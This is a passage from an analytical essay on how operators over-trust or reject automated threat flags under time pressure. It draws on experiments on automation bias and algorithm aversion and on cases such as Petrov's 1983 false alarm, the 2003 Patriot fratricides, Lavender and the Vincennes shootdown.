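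Later experiments help to explain the split, partly because they measured different kinds of reliance. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), people prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by working through logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60 per cent of the time. In the first experiment, 159 people each worked both with and without a countdown. When the advice came with the question, they followed bad advice (wrong or second-best) 51 per cent of the time without the countdown and 56 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.13). But participants who had worked against the clock kept working in much the same way after the countdown was gone, which would have hidden some of the effect. The second experiment therefore assigned each of 316 people to only one condition.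 In that experiment, the countdown increased reliance on bad advice when the advice came with the question (p = 0.008).

Asking people to answer before they see the advice may reduce this problem, but it takes time. In the first experiment with the countdown running, people who answered first followed bad advice 42 per cent of the time, against 56 per cent for those who saw the advice at once, but they took 56 seconds per puzzle instead of 39. A planning cell has time for that, but an air-defence crew usually doesn't, and the crew often notices the track because of the red symbol.

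In the pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a 10-second countdown. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its answer, average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. But the experts abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong advice equally often in each condition, in 19 of 280 cases (about 7 per cent). These mistakes averaged 28 percentage points from the truth with the countdown and 19 without it, although 19 cases per condition are too few to be sure of the difference.

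Relying more on an automated system when time is short can also be sensible. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After judging whether the faces matched, participants saw the answer from a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and could then change their own. They switched on 17.7 per cent of trials after a 2-second view and 14.8 per cent after 10 seconds. Their unaided answers were worse after the shorter view, so the system had more mistakes to correct. They did not accept significantly more of the system's errors when hurried, but the system made only two errors at each time limit, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

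*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making during Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes the experiment closest to responding to a threat flag, in which military participants played drone operators and had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack. *Split-Second Decisions*, which appears to report the same experiment, says that cadets and officers followed more wrong recommendations when they had AI advice, but that time pressure did not increase this tendency. Some of the advice was obviously wrong, however. Four seconds may be enough to reject a recommendation to bomb a position full of civilians but far too little to notice that a plausible radar track belongs to an airliner.

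The difficulty of the task probably accounts for more of the disagreement. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) found that the tendency to comply under time pressure helped more when targets were hard to find than when they were easy to find. Someone who can see the answer in two seconds needs the aid less than someone who would need thirty and has little else to go on. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, found that people searched images less under time pressure, and also when they had an aid. A hurried operator with an aid may therefore look at very little of the screen and still feel that it confirms the flag.

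### Petrov's minutes

The best-known case of an officer rejecting a machine's warning took place just after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a Soviet command centre south of Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The system reported the launch of one US intercontinental missile, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov's job was to assess the warning and report to his superiors, who would decide whether to retaliate. US-Soviet relations were very tense because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks before.

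Petrov had no confirmation from ground radar, which worked independently of the satellites. But radar could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, several minutes after launch, so at first the lack of a detection was not evidence against an attack. He told the BBC in 2013 that satellite radar operators had registered no missiles either, but that they were only a support service and he was required to rely on the computer. After about five minutes, he reported a malfunction.

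Petrov said in later interviews that he doubted the warning because it showed only five missiles, and he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds. He also did not fully trust the system, which was new, and doubted that the warning could have passed all the verification stages so quickly. He described a gut feeling as well, but put his confidence at about 50-50. He said he became sure only after about 23 minutes had passed and nothing had happened. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellites had registered as missile exhaust.

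The number of missiles was good evidence, and Petrov could read it immediately. The software was built to detect launches, while Petrov asked whether the launches made sense as a war plan. If he thought a fault was 20 times as likely as a real attack to produce such a low count, the count should have cut his odds of an attack by a factor of 20. Even if he still thought the chance of an attack was 50%, he had good reason not to report one. A retaliatory strike could not have stopped missiles already in flight, so waiting risked much less than a false report did.

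Luck still played a large part. The same fault could have produced 200 false launches, and Petrov's main argument would then have supported the warning. His assumption about American plans could also have been wrong, since Soviet leaders feared a small surprise strike on their command posts. Petrov thought that his civilian education had mattered and that his colleagues, who were trained to follow orders, might have passed the alarm on. Nobody can know whether his superiors would then have launched. The case shows that a few minutes can be enough for a useful check, but one success is little evidence of how often officers who reason this way would be right.

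### The proposal for five seconds

In 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, as long as Congress was notified. The aim is to make human approval the default and to require a justification for removing it.

The rule would not cover defensive systems that cannot work with any delay. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* gives the examples of Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles by destroying incoming rockets within milliseconds, and of guns that shoot down artillery shells and mortar rounds. The rule would apply by default to lethal decisions about people or platforms, such as vehicles and ships, when the engagement is not time-critical.

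This exclusion depends on knowing what the target is. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that it had classified as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew had less than ten seconds to decide. An exemption for incoming missiles might therefore have covered the jet, which had two men aboard, and removed the delay meant to give the crew time to catch the misclassification.

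ARI takes its lower limit from the driving research. It argues that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness and that the benefit of more time shrinks after about seven. The experiment by Lu and colleagues supports this only for simple perception, since speed judgments kept improving well beyond seven seconds. The evidence for the upper limit is weaker. ARI cites combat-identification research in which position updates delayed by about ten seconds made identification worse. That shows the harm of giving soldiers old information, not of giving them time to think about current information.

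ARI concedes that five seconds may be too long in some fights, because an American system that has to wait will be at a disadvantage if China or Russia fields weapons that engage at machine speed. But it argues that communication and computing delays already slow many American systems, and that even fast ones such as Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, leave a supervisor a few seconds to intervene. That argument is fair when the five seconds can overlap with a step that already takes time, but it does not help a ship that would lose its last chance to intercept by waiting.

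Five seconds may also be too few. A crew cannot usually call an aircraft, wait for the pilot and judge the answer in that time. If no useful check fits into the window, the operator makes the same decision five seconds later with a lower chance of interception. ARI accepts that less than ten seconds was not enough for the crew in the Tornado case, and describes five as a minimum that makes a better decision possible, alongside training and better displays. The five-second minimum seems most useful for ruling out designs that leave no time. A rule for a particular weapon would be better based on the checks its operators can make and how long each one takes.

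### Which check to make first

An operator with time for only one check should usually use a source independent of the flag, such as a radio call, a different type of sensor or a flight schedule, because it can most change the estimated odds that the threat is real. These checks are often slow, which is another reason to start with them, since the crew can do other things while it waits.

The next step is the smallest action that the operator can undo. An air-defence crew might assign an interceptor without launching it, or tell the aircraft to turn, which also tests whether it is under friendly control. A school guard who sees a gun alert can lock an inner door and look at the live camera before anyone confronts the student. A targeting officer can move a building to the next day's list. The operator has to know beforehand that the action is reversible. ARI recounts another Patriot engagement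 in 2003 in which a director ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically.

Rereading the same display is the lowest priority, along with reading the machine's explanation if it only restates the data behind the flag. These checks can reveal a gross mistake, such as a track the software has placed in the wrong country, but calling someone who can see the aircraft is probably a better use of the time.

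The operator also has to interpret a check that returns no result. In the raid, half of airliners and 95 per cent of attackers give no plausible answer to the radio call, so silence raises the probability of an attack from 92 to about 96 per cent, but only if the pilot had time to reply. If the crew has to decide three seconds after making the call, silence is almost no evidence of an attack, and the probability is still 92 per cent.

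## How operators come to follow a wrong flag

An operator who has time for a useful check may skip it or misread the result. Early research on this came from aviation, where psychologists watched students and pilots follow computer prompts that their own instruments contradicted. The research points to four mechanisms, which often work together: operators accept the flag instead of looking for evidence, interpret later evidence differently because of the flag, stop watching when the machine is reliable, and feel that responsibility is shared.

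### The flag replaces the search

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether a computer aid makes people less watchful. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students worked at a simple flight simulator. Keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick took most of their attention, but they also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this half that the aid could be wrong and said that the gauges and the map were always right.

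Each student faced 100 events over eight trials. The aid gave no prompt for six of them, and students with the aid missed an average of 41 per cent of those six. Students who worked without an aid missed 3 per cent of the same events. On another six events, the aid prompted an action that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students took that action 65 per cent of the time. Nearly a quarter followed all six wrong prompts, and only one student followed none.

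These students expected the aid to make some mistakes. On average they guessed that its directions were correct about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94. Skitka's explanation is that people avoid mental effort when they can. Checking a gauge took some attention away from the joystick task, and the prompt seemed to make the check unnecessary.

The aid still improved overall results. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. A threat classifier could likewise improve a battery's overall record and still cause a shootdown that an unaided crew would have avoided.

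### The flag changes what the operator sees

Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system gave a false engine fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

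Some pilots may have believed that they had checked. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" cues that would be expected with a real fault but had not been present. An operator may therefore sincerely but wrongly tell an investigator that they looked for confirmation.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, in which operators never look at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know about it and follow the machine anyway. Putting a second sensor on the screen may help an operator who didn't look but will do little for one who looked and discounted what it showed. The paper also reports that in Skitka's early work, when the contrary information was easy to see, people who believed that computers make better decisions were much more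 likely to follow wrong advice. When the information was harder to get, attention and effort mattered more.

Ambiguous evidence is especially easy to misread. An aircraft descending towards an airbase is probably landing, but a crew that has just seen a missile symbol may take the descent as new confirmation of an attack, even if the descent helped trigger the flag.

### Reliable machines breed inattention

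If a machine's flags are right 99 times in 100, an operator who stops checking them has about a 60 per cent chance of getting through the next 50 without a mistake. Each correct flag makes checking seem like a waste of time. Kahn and colleagues give the example of Tesla's then president, who tested the company's Autopilot in 2016 and wrote that he had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

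Watching for a rare failure is also hard work. After the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, Army general Michael Vane asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer is that people are very poor at this. An operator who has only been monitoring is slower to notice that something is wrong and then needs time to work out what is happening before intervening.

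Experience does not reliably protect people from a computer's mistakes. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which wrong computer recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although the least experienced followed them most. In one of Mosier's studies, experienced pilots were more likely than others to miss a problem that the automation had not flagged.

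Organisations can become complacent too. According to Hawley, the Army was very pleased with Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War, then cut the training and experience of its crews. He had warned in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode. After the 2003 shootdowns, a member of the investigating team told him his paper had predicted everything that happened.

### Responsibility feels shared

People generally put less effort into a task they share. For example, they cheer less loudly in a crowd than alone. Skitka and her colleagues suggest that something similar happens when a computer is part of the team. The operator feels that the machine has taken over some of the checking, and may also defer to it as an authority.

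Telling operators that they are accountable may not stop them from following a wrong flag. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed accountability on pilots in an experiment, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors. But the researchers made that comparison afterwards, and it may only show that careful pilots tend to feel accountable.

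### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how far people would defer to a machine that had no information about the correct answer. Participants controlled a simulated armed drone over 12 destinations. At each one, they saw eight grey aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds apiece, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. They had no time limit for answering.

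Participants chose, rated their confidence, and then heard from a robot that seemed to have seen the same images but could not process images. The robot disagreed with the participant in half of the trials, whether or not the participant was right. Participants then chose again and decided whether to fire a missile. They received no feedback during the task on whether their choices were correct.

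| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 US adults |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Answers kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

UC Merced's press release, *Study* (2024), rounds these results to about two-thirds of people changing their minds and accuracy falling from about 70 to 50 per cent. The two-thirds is a share of decisions, not of people, and the fall in accuracy applies to the trials in which the robot disagreed.

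The robot's appearance made little difference. In the laboratory, a life-sized machine was no more persuasive than its image on a wall. Online, participants reversed 67.9 per cent of their answers when a humanlike robot disagreed, and 65.1 per cent when a plain machine disagreed in a text box. The second figure is more useful here because a military display is much more like the text box.

People deferred selectively, though. Those who kept their answer against the robot's advice had started out more confident than those who changed it (66 versus 49 on a 100-point scale in the laboratory). Participants were also more likely to change a wrong answer than a correct one, and less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally".

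Many of the participants' reversals were reasonable given what they believed. Online participants rated the robot as clearly better at the task than themselves. If someone thinks their own answer is 55 per cent likely to be right and the robot is right 80 per cent of the time, then once the robot disagrees, their answer is only about 23 per cent likely to be right, and they should switch. Their mistake was to believe the robot was skilled, and they had few ways to discover otherwise. A robot that was right 90 per cent of the time would have disagreed with a typical laboratory participant in about 4 of the 12 trials. The actual robot disagreed in 6, which was only a weak clue that their belief was wrong.

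The experiment therefore shows that people who are unsure of their memory and can't check anything readily defer to a machine that seems competent. It does not show that an air-defence officer would ignore a radio call or a second radar, because the participants were not trained operators and had no second source. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble military target identification and was not particularly stressful. The experiment also had no human adviser, so it cannot show whether people defer more to a machine than to another person.

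The lack of feedback is the most realistic part of the study. Like these participants, a targeting cell that never learns who was in the building can keep trusting a poor system.

### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado and killed its two crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry.

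The Tornado was returning from Iraq and had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The designers had based the software's criteria for this label on missiles from all over the world, which made the criteria so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

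The crew did check the aircraft by sending it an electronic query known as IFF (identification friend or foe), which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They got no answer. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send the encrypted query but had not loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used.

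The lack of an IFF reply was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because Patriot already used it as one of the criteria for identifying a hostile missile. A crew that saw the symbol, queried the track and got no reply could easily take the silence as a second sign of an attack, when the symbol was already partly based on it.

The crew also couldn't see much of the airspace. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

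The crew had about one minute to act, according to the board. ARI gives less than ten seconds, but the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, so its figure is the better one to use. A minute might have been enough to make a call through the neighbouring battery. Waiting would probably have worked too, because the board found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

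The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found the same faults across the whole Patriot force. Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The panel put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, a missile would have to be about 12,000 times as likely as a friendly aircraft to trigger a flag before a crew could be 75 per cent sure that a flag meant an attack. The real odds varied by place and hour, and a crew defending itself might act when less sure. Even to be 50 per cent sure, the crew would need a system that was 4,000 times as likely to flag a missile as a friendly aircraft.

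Patriot's good record against ballistic missiles did not justify trusting its anti-radiation missile label. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the campaign, nine of them successful ones against ballistic missiles. The other two targets were a US Navy jet that the system had labelled a ballistic missile and the Tornado. The Tornado was the only supposed anti-radiation missile that an American crew fired at, and the shot killed two allies.

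The case is a standard example of automation bias, and Jovchevski and colleagues write that the Patriot crews complied even though they had noticed some displays were wrong. The British summary mentions no such warning sign for the crew that shot down the Tornado. According to the summary, that crew made the available electronic check, got the answer it would expect from an enemy, and followed its rules of engagement. US Central Command found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew could perhaps have used its minute better, but most of the fault lay with the people who wrote the criteria, the rules and the training.

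### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units looked for a way to recheck targets before firing. Hawley says they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. According to Kahn and colleagues, Army guidance from 2002 had made automatic engagement the default, whereas the Navy has several sailors identify each track on its similar Aegis system, even when the system could do it alone.

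On 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were returning to their ship and were near Karbala when a Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile. The command centre designated the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile and judged that the battery itself was the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that these reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". After the centre acted, two interceptors launched and killed Lieutenant Nathan White in his F/A-18.

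Central Command says both batteries mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley believes radar interference created a false track and that the interceptor, with no missile there, homed in on the jet. Either way, the second report should have added much less confidence than it did, because it came from the same type of system as the first.

The accounts also differ on the order to fire. The Post reports that the centre ordered the launch. According to Hawley, the tactical director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that a ready launcher would fire by itself in automatic mode. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the engagement. Hawley thought this was unfair because the board was judging with hindsight. Central Command told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

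If Hawley is right, the director was wrong about the system's mode. But the units' improvised safeguard had turned an order to prepare into an order to fire, and one person had to remember this during an apparent attack. The Army later added a setting that requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement.

### Lavender

The question of fault is sharpest with Lavender, Israel's system for finding suspected combatants in Gaza, because the targets were people and operators usually had more than seconds to act. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had allowed staff to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. According to the report, officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, even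 though they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, calls the reporting politically contested.

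The two accounts conflict over what Lavender is and what the rules required, but officers could have approved names in seconds even if a written directive required them to examine each target. The testimony of six officers isn't enough to establish how long a typical review took. Without review logs, an outsider can't determine how common the 20-second approvals were or whether officers followed the directive.

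If the officers' account is accurate, the check could not have caught the most important error, a civilian man listed as a fighter. Confirming that a target is male may reveal that the system has picked a woman by mistake, but an officer who did this perfectly would still approve nearly every wrongly listed man.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if operators had no reasonable time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias. That seems right where commanders set the pace or told staff to accept the list. But an officer who was free to spend an hour on a name and chose to spend 20 seconds would bear much more of the fault.

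Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, points out that a system that displays one "best" target has already removed the alternatives, so the officer using it can only approve or reject what is on the screen. Longer reviews would not solve this problem, since even an officer with no automation bias cannot weigh an option that never appeared.

### Signs that operators are following too readily

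A high rate of agreement with the machine does not prove that anything is wrong. When 92 per cent of flags are correct, a good operator will follow most of them. These signs are more informative:

- Approvals take less time than the quickest check that could change the decision. If it takes 40 seconds to reach headquarters and crews fire after 20, nobody is waiting for an answer.
- Operators approve flags without consulting any source that the machine did not use, although one was available and there was time.
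- They follow the same share of flags on a quiet day as in a raid, or after the system has moved to terrain where nobody has tested it.
- The reason they record only restates the flag, such as "the system classified it as a missile".
- They report a confirming cue that the recordings do not show.
- They grow more confident each time another screen repeats the same report, without asking where it came from.
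- They miss threats that the machine has not flagged but that a crew without the machine would have noticed.
- They answer a question about a target with "The AI already checked that", a phrase that Talbert considers one of the most dangerous in an operations centre.

Operators can also test themselves before the next flag appears by trying to name something they could realistically observe in the time available that would make them reject it. If they can't name anything, they have already decided to follow the flag.

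## How operators come to reject a correct flag

An operator can reject a correct flag without misjudging the machine. In the raid from the earlier examples, a crew is right to hold fire on flagged tracks after a plausible radio answer, even though this lets 95 attackers through. The refusal is algorithm aversion only if the operator gave the flag less weight than its accuracy warranted. Researchers usually look for this by testing whether people turn down a machine that outperforms them, or by comparing how people respond to the same advice when it is attributed to a machine or to a person.

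### After a visible mistake

The standard work on the subject is *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. In five experiments, participants chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example about how well business students would do. Some first watched the model make forecasts and saw its mistakes. They had less confidence in it afterwards and chose it less often, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. People lost confidence in the model faster than in the person when both made the same mistake.

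Losing some confidence after a mistake is reasonable. Suppose a crew in the raid thinks its classifier is either working as tested, with 8 per cent of its flags false, or badly degraded, with 40 per cent false, and puts the odds at 9 to 1 that it is working as tested. A false flag is five times as likely from the degraded classifier, so one false flag cuts the odds to 1.8 to 1. Five correct flags in a row would then raise them to about 15 to 1. The crew becomes averse to the classifier if it remembers the false flag but gives no credit for the five correct ones.

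*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) lists several other possible causes, including a wish to keep control, moral or emotional qualms, and a belief that people have unique skills. People may also expect a person to learn from a mistake and a program to repeat it. That expectation is often right for a military classifier that cannot change after approval, but it justifies distrusting only the kind of flag that was wrong, such as Patriot's anti-radiation missile label after the Tornado shootdown.

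### After many false alarms

On the quiet day in the earlier example, only 4.5 per cent of flags are right. If a crew sees 20 flags, there is about a 40 per cent chance that all of them are false. The crew learns to ignore flags, and on that day it should not fire on a flag alone. When a raid begins, 92 per cent of flags are right, but the crew may keep ignoring them because it learned about them only on quiet days. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

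People often compromise by responding to about the same share of alarms as are true, which works badly. In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton found that about nine in ten participants did this. If three-quarters of the alarms were true, for example, they responded to about three-quarters. In the raid, a crew that did the same would reject 8 per cent of its flags, and unless it could tell which flags were false, nearly all the ones it rejected would be correct.

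False alarms do not always lead operators to ignore true ones. In a 2009 study, Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 collision alerts given to American air traffic controllers, 45 per cent of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded later. Controllers can see both aircraft on their screens, and they often turned one away before the alert sounded. An operator who cannot check a flag independently has no such way to tell true alarms from false ones, and is probably much more likely to ignore both.

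An organisation can also reject flags on behalf of all its operators. The US Federal Aviation Administration had restricted a system at Guam that warned controllers about aircraft flying too low, because it produced too many nuisance alerts. In 1997 a Korean Air jet descended into a hill there without setting off the warning, and 228 people died. The National Transportation Safety Board listed the restriction as a contributing cause.

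### When the harm would be grave

An operator should require stronger evidence when a strike could kill many civilians. This caution is algorithm aversion only if the operator requires more evidence to act on a machine's flag than on one from an equally accurate person.

*Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026) reports two experiments on how 2,015 Israeli military personnel responded to a close replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting. The researchers had set out to learn whether people would defer more to AI because it seems objective and efficient, according to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

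*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study that Shereshevsky ran with two other researchers. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The gap was especially clear when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

The gap can widen in those cases even if people trust the machine just as much. Suppose an officer thinks that human analysts are right 90 per cent of the time and the system 85 per cent. If a strike requires 75 per cent confidence, the officer approves it if either source recommends it. If the danger to bystanders raises the requirement to 88 per cent, the officer approves it only if the analysts recommend it. Whether that is a mistake depends on the two sources' actual accuracy, which an experiment with invented strikes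 cannot establish.

The gap shrank when participants saw more of the information behind the recommendation. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), explanatory features reduced the aversion. A reader's comment below the post describes the added information as three items of source data. Shereshevsky writes that more detail "eliminated the gap", but the abstract's wording is safer because a gap too small for the experiment to detect may have remained. More approval is not always an improvement, since source data could also make a wrong recommendation more convincing.

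Shereshevsky also reports no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. The comparison shows that participants did not favour the machine over human officers, but it cannot show that they approved the right number of strikes, because they could have trusted both too readily. According to the same reader's comment, men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes, so some of the variation had little to do with the system.

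### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn and colleagues) measured both errors in one experiment, which compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most trials they then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice had an equal, random chance of being right or wrong. The researchers counted the two errors only in the easier trials, in which participants could see enough to check the advice.

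Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. The totals include trials in which the advice was correct and this error was impossible. Among trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and concludes that aversion was far more common than automation bias. These figures almost certainly include people who already agreed with the advice, apparently because the paper counted everyone who did not switch. Cadets completed 516 easy trials with AI advice. The advice was correct in about half of them, or 258, and the paper counts 229 of those as aversion. If all 229 were real refusals, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in at least 89 per cent of those 258 trials.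 Yet the same cadets had identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly in practice.

A rough correction assumes that the cadets were as accurate as in practice. They would then have started out wrong in about 59 of the 258 trials with correct advice. They switched in about 29 of those, which leaves about 30 real refusals, compared with 20 cases of following wrong advice. The cadets had no time limit in practice and may have been less accurate with one, so the true number of refusals could be higher. The split between right and wrong advice may also have been slightly uneven. Even so, the two errors were probably much closer in number than the uncorrected counts of 229 and 20.

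On these estimates, correct advice changed a cadet's wrong answer about half the time, while wrong advice changed a right answer only about a tenth of the time. That looks more like checking the advice against the picture than distrusting it. Cadets also changed their answers almost as often on a human analyst's advice as on an AI's, so their reluctance was not specific to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

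The advice was also right only half the time, which is no better than a coin toss when there are two possible answers, so a cadet who was right 77 per cent of the time would have done best to ignore it. The participants could not have known this, just as those in the experiment by Holbrook and colleagues did not know that their robot was guessing. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the source had been extensively tested, while being told this made little difference to the young civilians. Asking about testing is a good habit for a future officer, but in this experiment the advice was no more likely to be right when the source was described as tested.

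The cadets' resistance to wrong advice may come from their training, but the experiment cannot show this. The cadets took part in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, and fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey. The cadets were also much better at the task than the civilians, who got only 52 per cent right in practice. The difference in following wrong advice still remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

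The civilian data came from an earlier experiment with 9,000 adults, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a brief introduction to AI could move a crew from aversion to overreliance.

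### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite this as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, contradicts that account.

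The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. The airliner climbed along a civil air corridor towards Dubai, on a course that brought it close to the ship. The captain, Will Rogers, turned the firing key about seven minutes after the ship's radar first detected it. Investigators later compared the system's data tapes with what the crew had said and remembered:

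| | Aegis recordings | Crew reports |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder reply | Mode III, code 6760, which the tower had assigned to the flight | Mode II, code 1100, which intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to nearly 13,000 feet at missile launch | Descending in the final half-minute; several people remembered 7,000 to 8,000 feet |
| Speed near the end | About 380 knots | Increasing; one operator remembered 445 knots |
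| Type of aircraft | None determined by the system | F-14 |

The F-14 report began with a misleading signal. A sailor queried the aircraft with a separate device, which received replies from a distance set by hand. The sailor had set it to the area around Bandar Abbas, and it did not follow the airliner as it flew away. Unusual atmospheric conditions may have let the device pick up a military aircraft at the airfield. The sailor announced an F-14, and another operator added that label to the track on the large screen, so the identity displayed from then on was one a person had entered.

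The altitude error is harder to explain. A petty officer repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, although the display at his station would have shown it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed this on without checking his own display, and the large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude. General George Crist, whose command had ordered the investigation, cited "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack reject information that doesn't fit.

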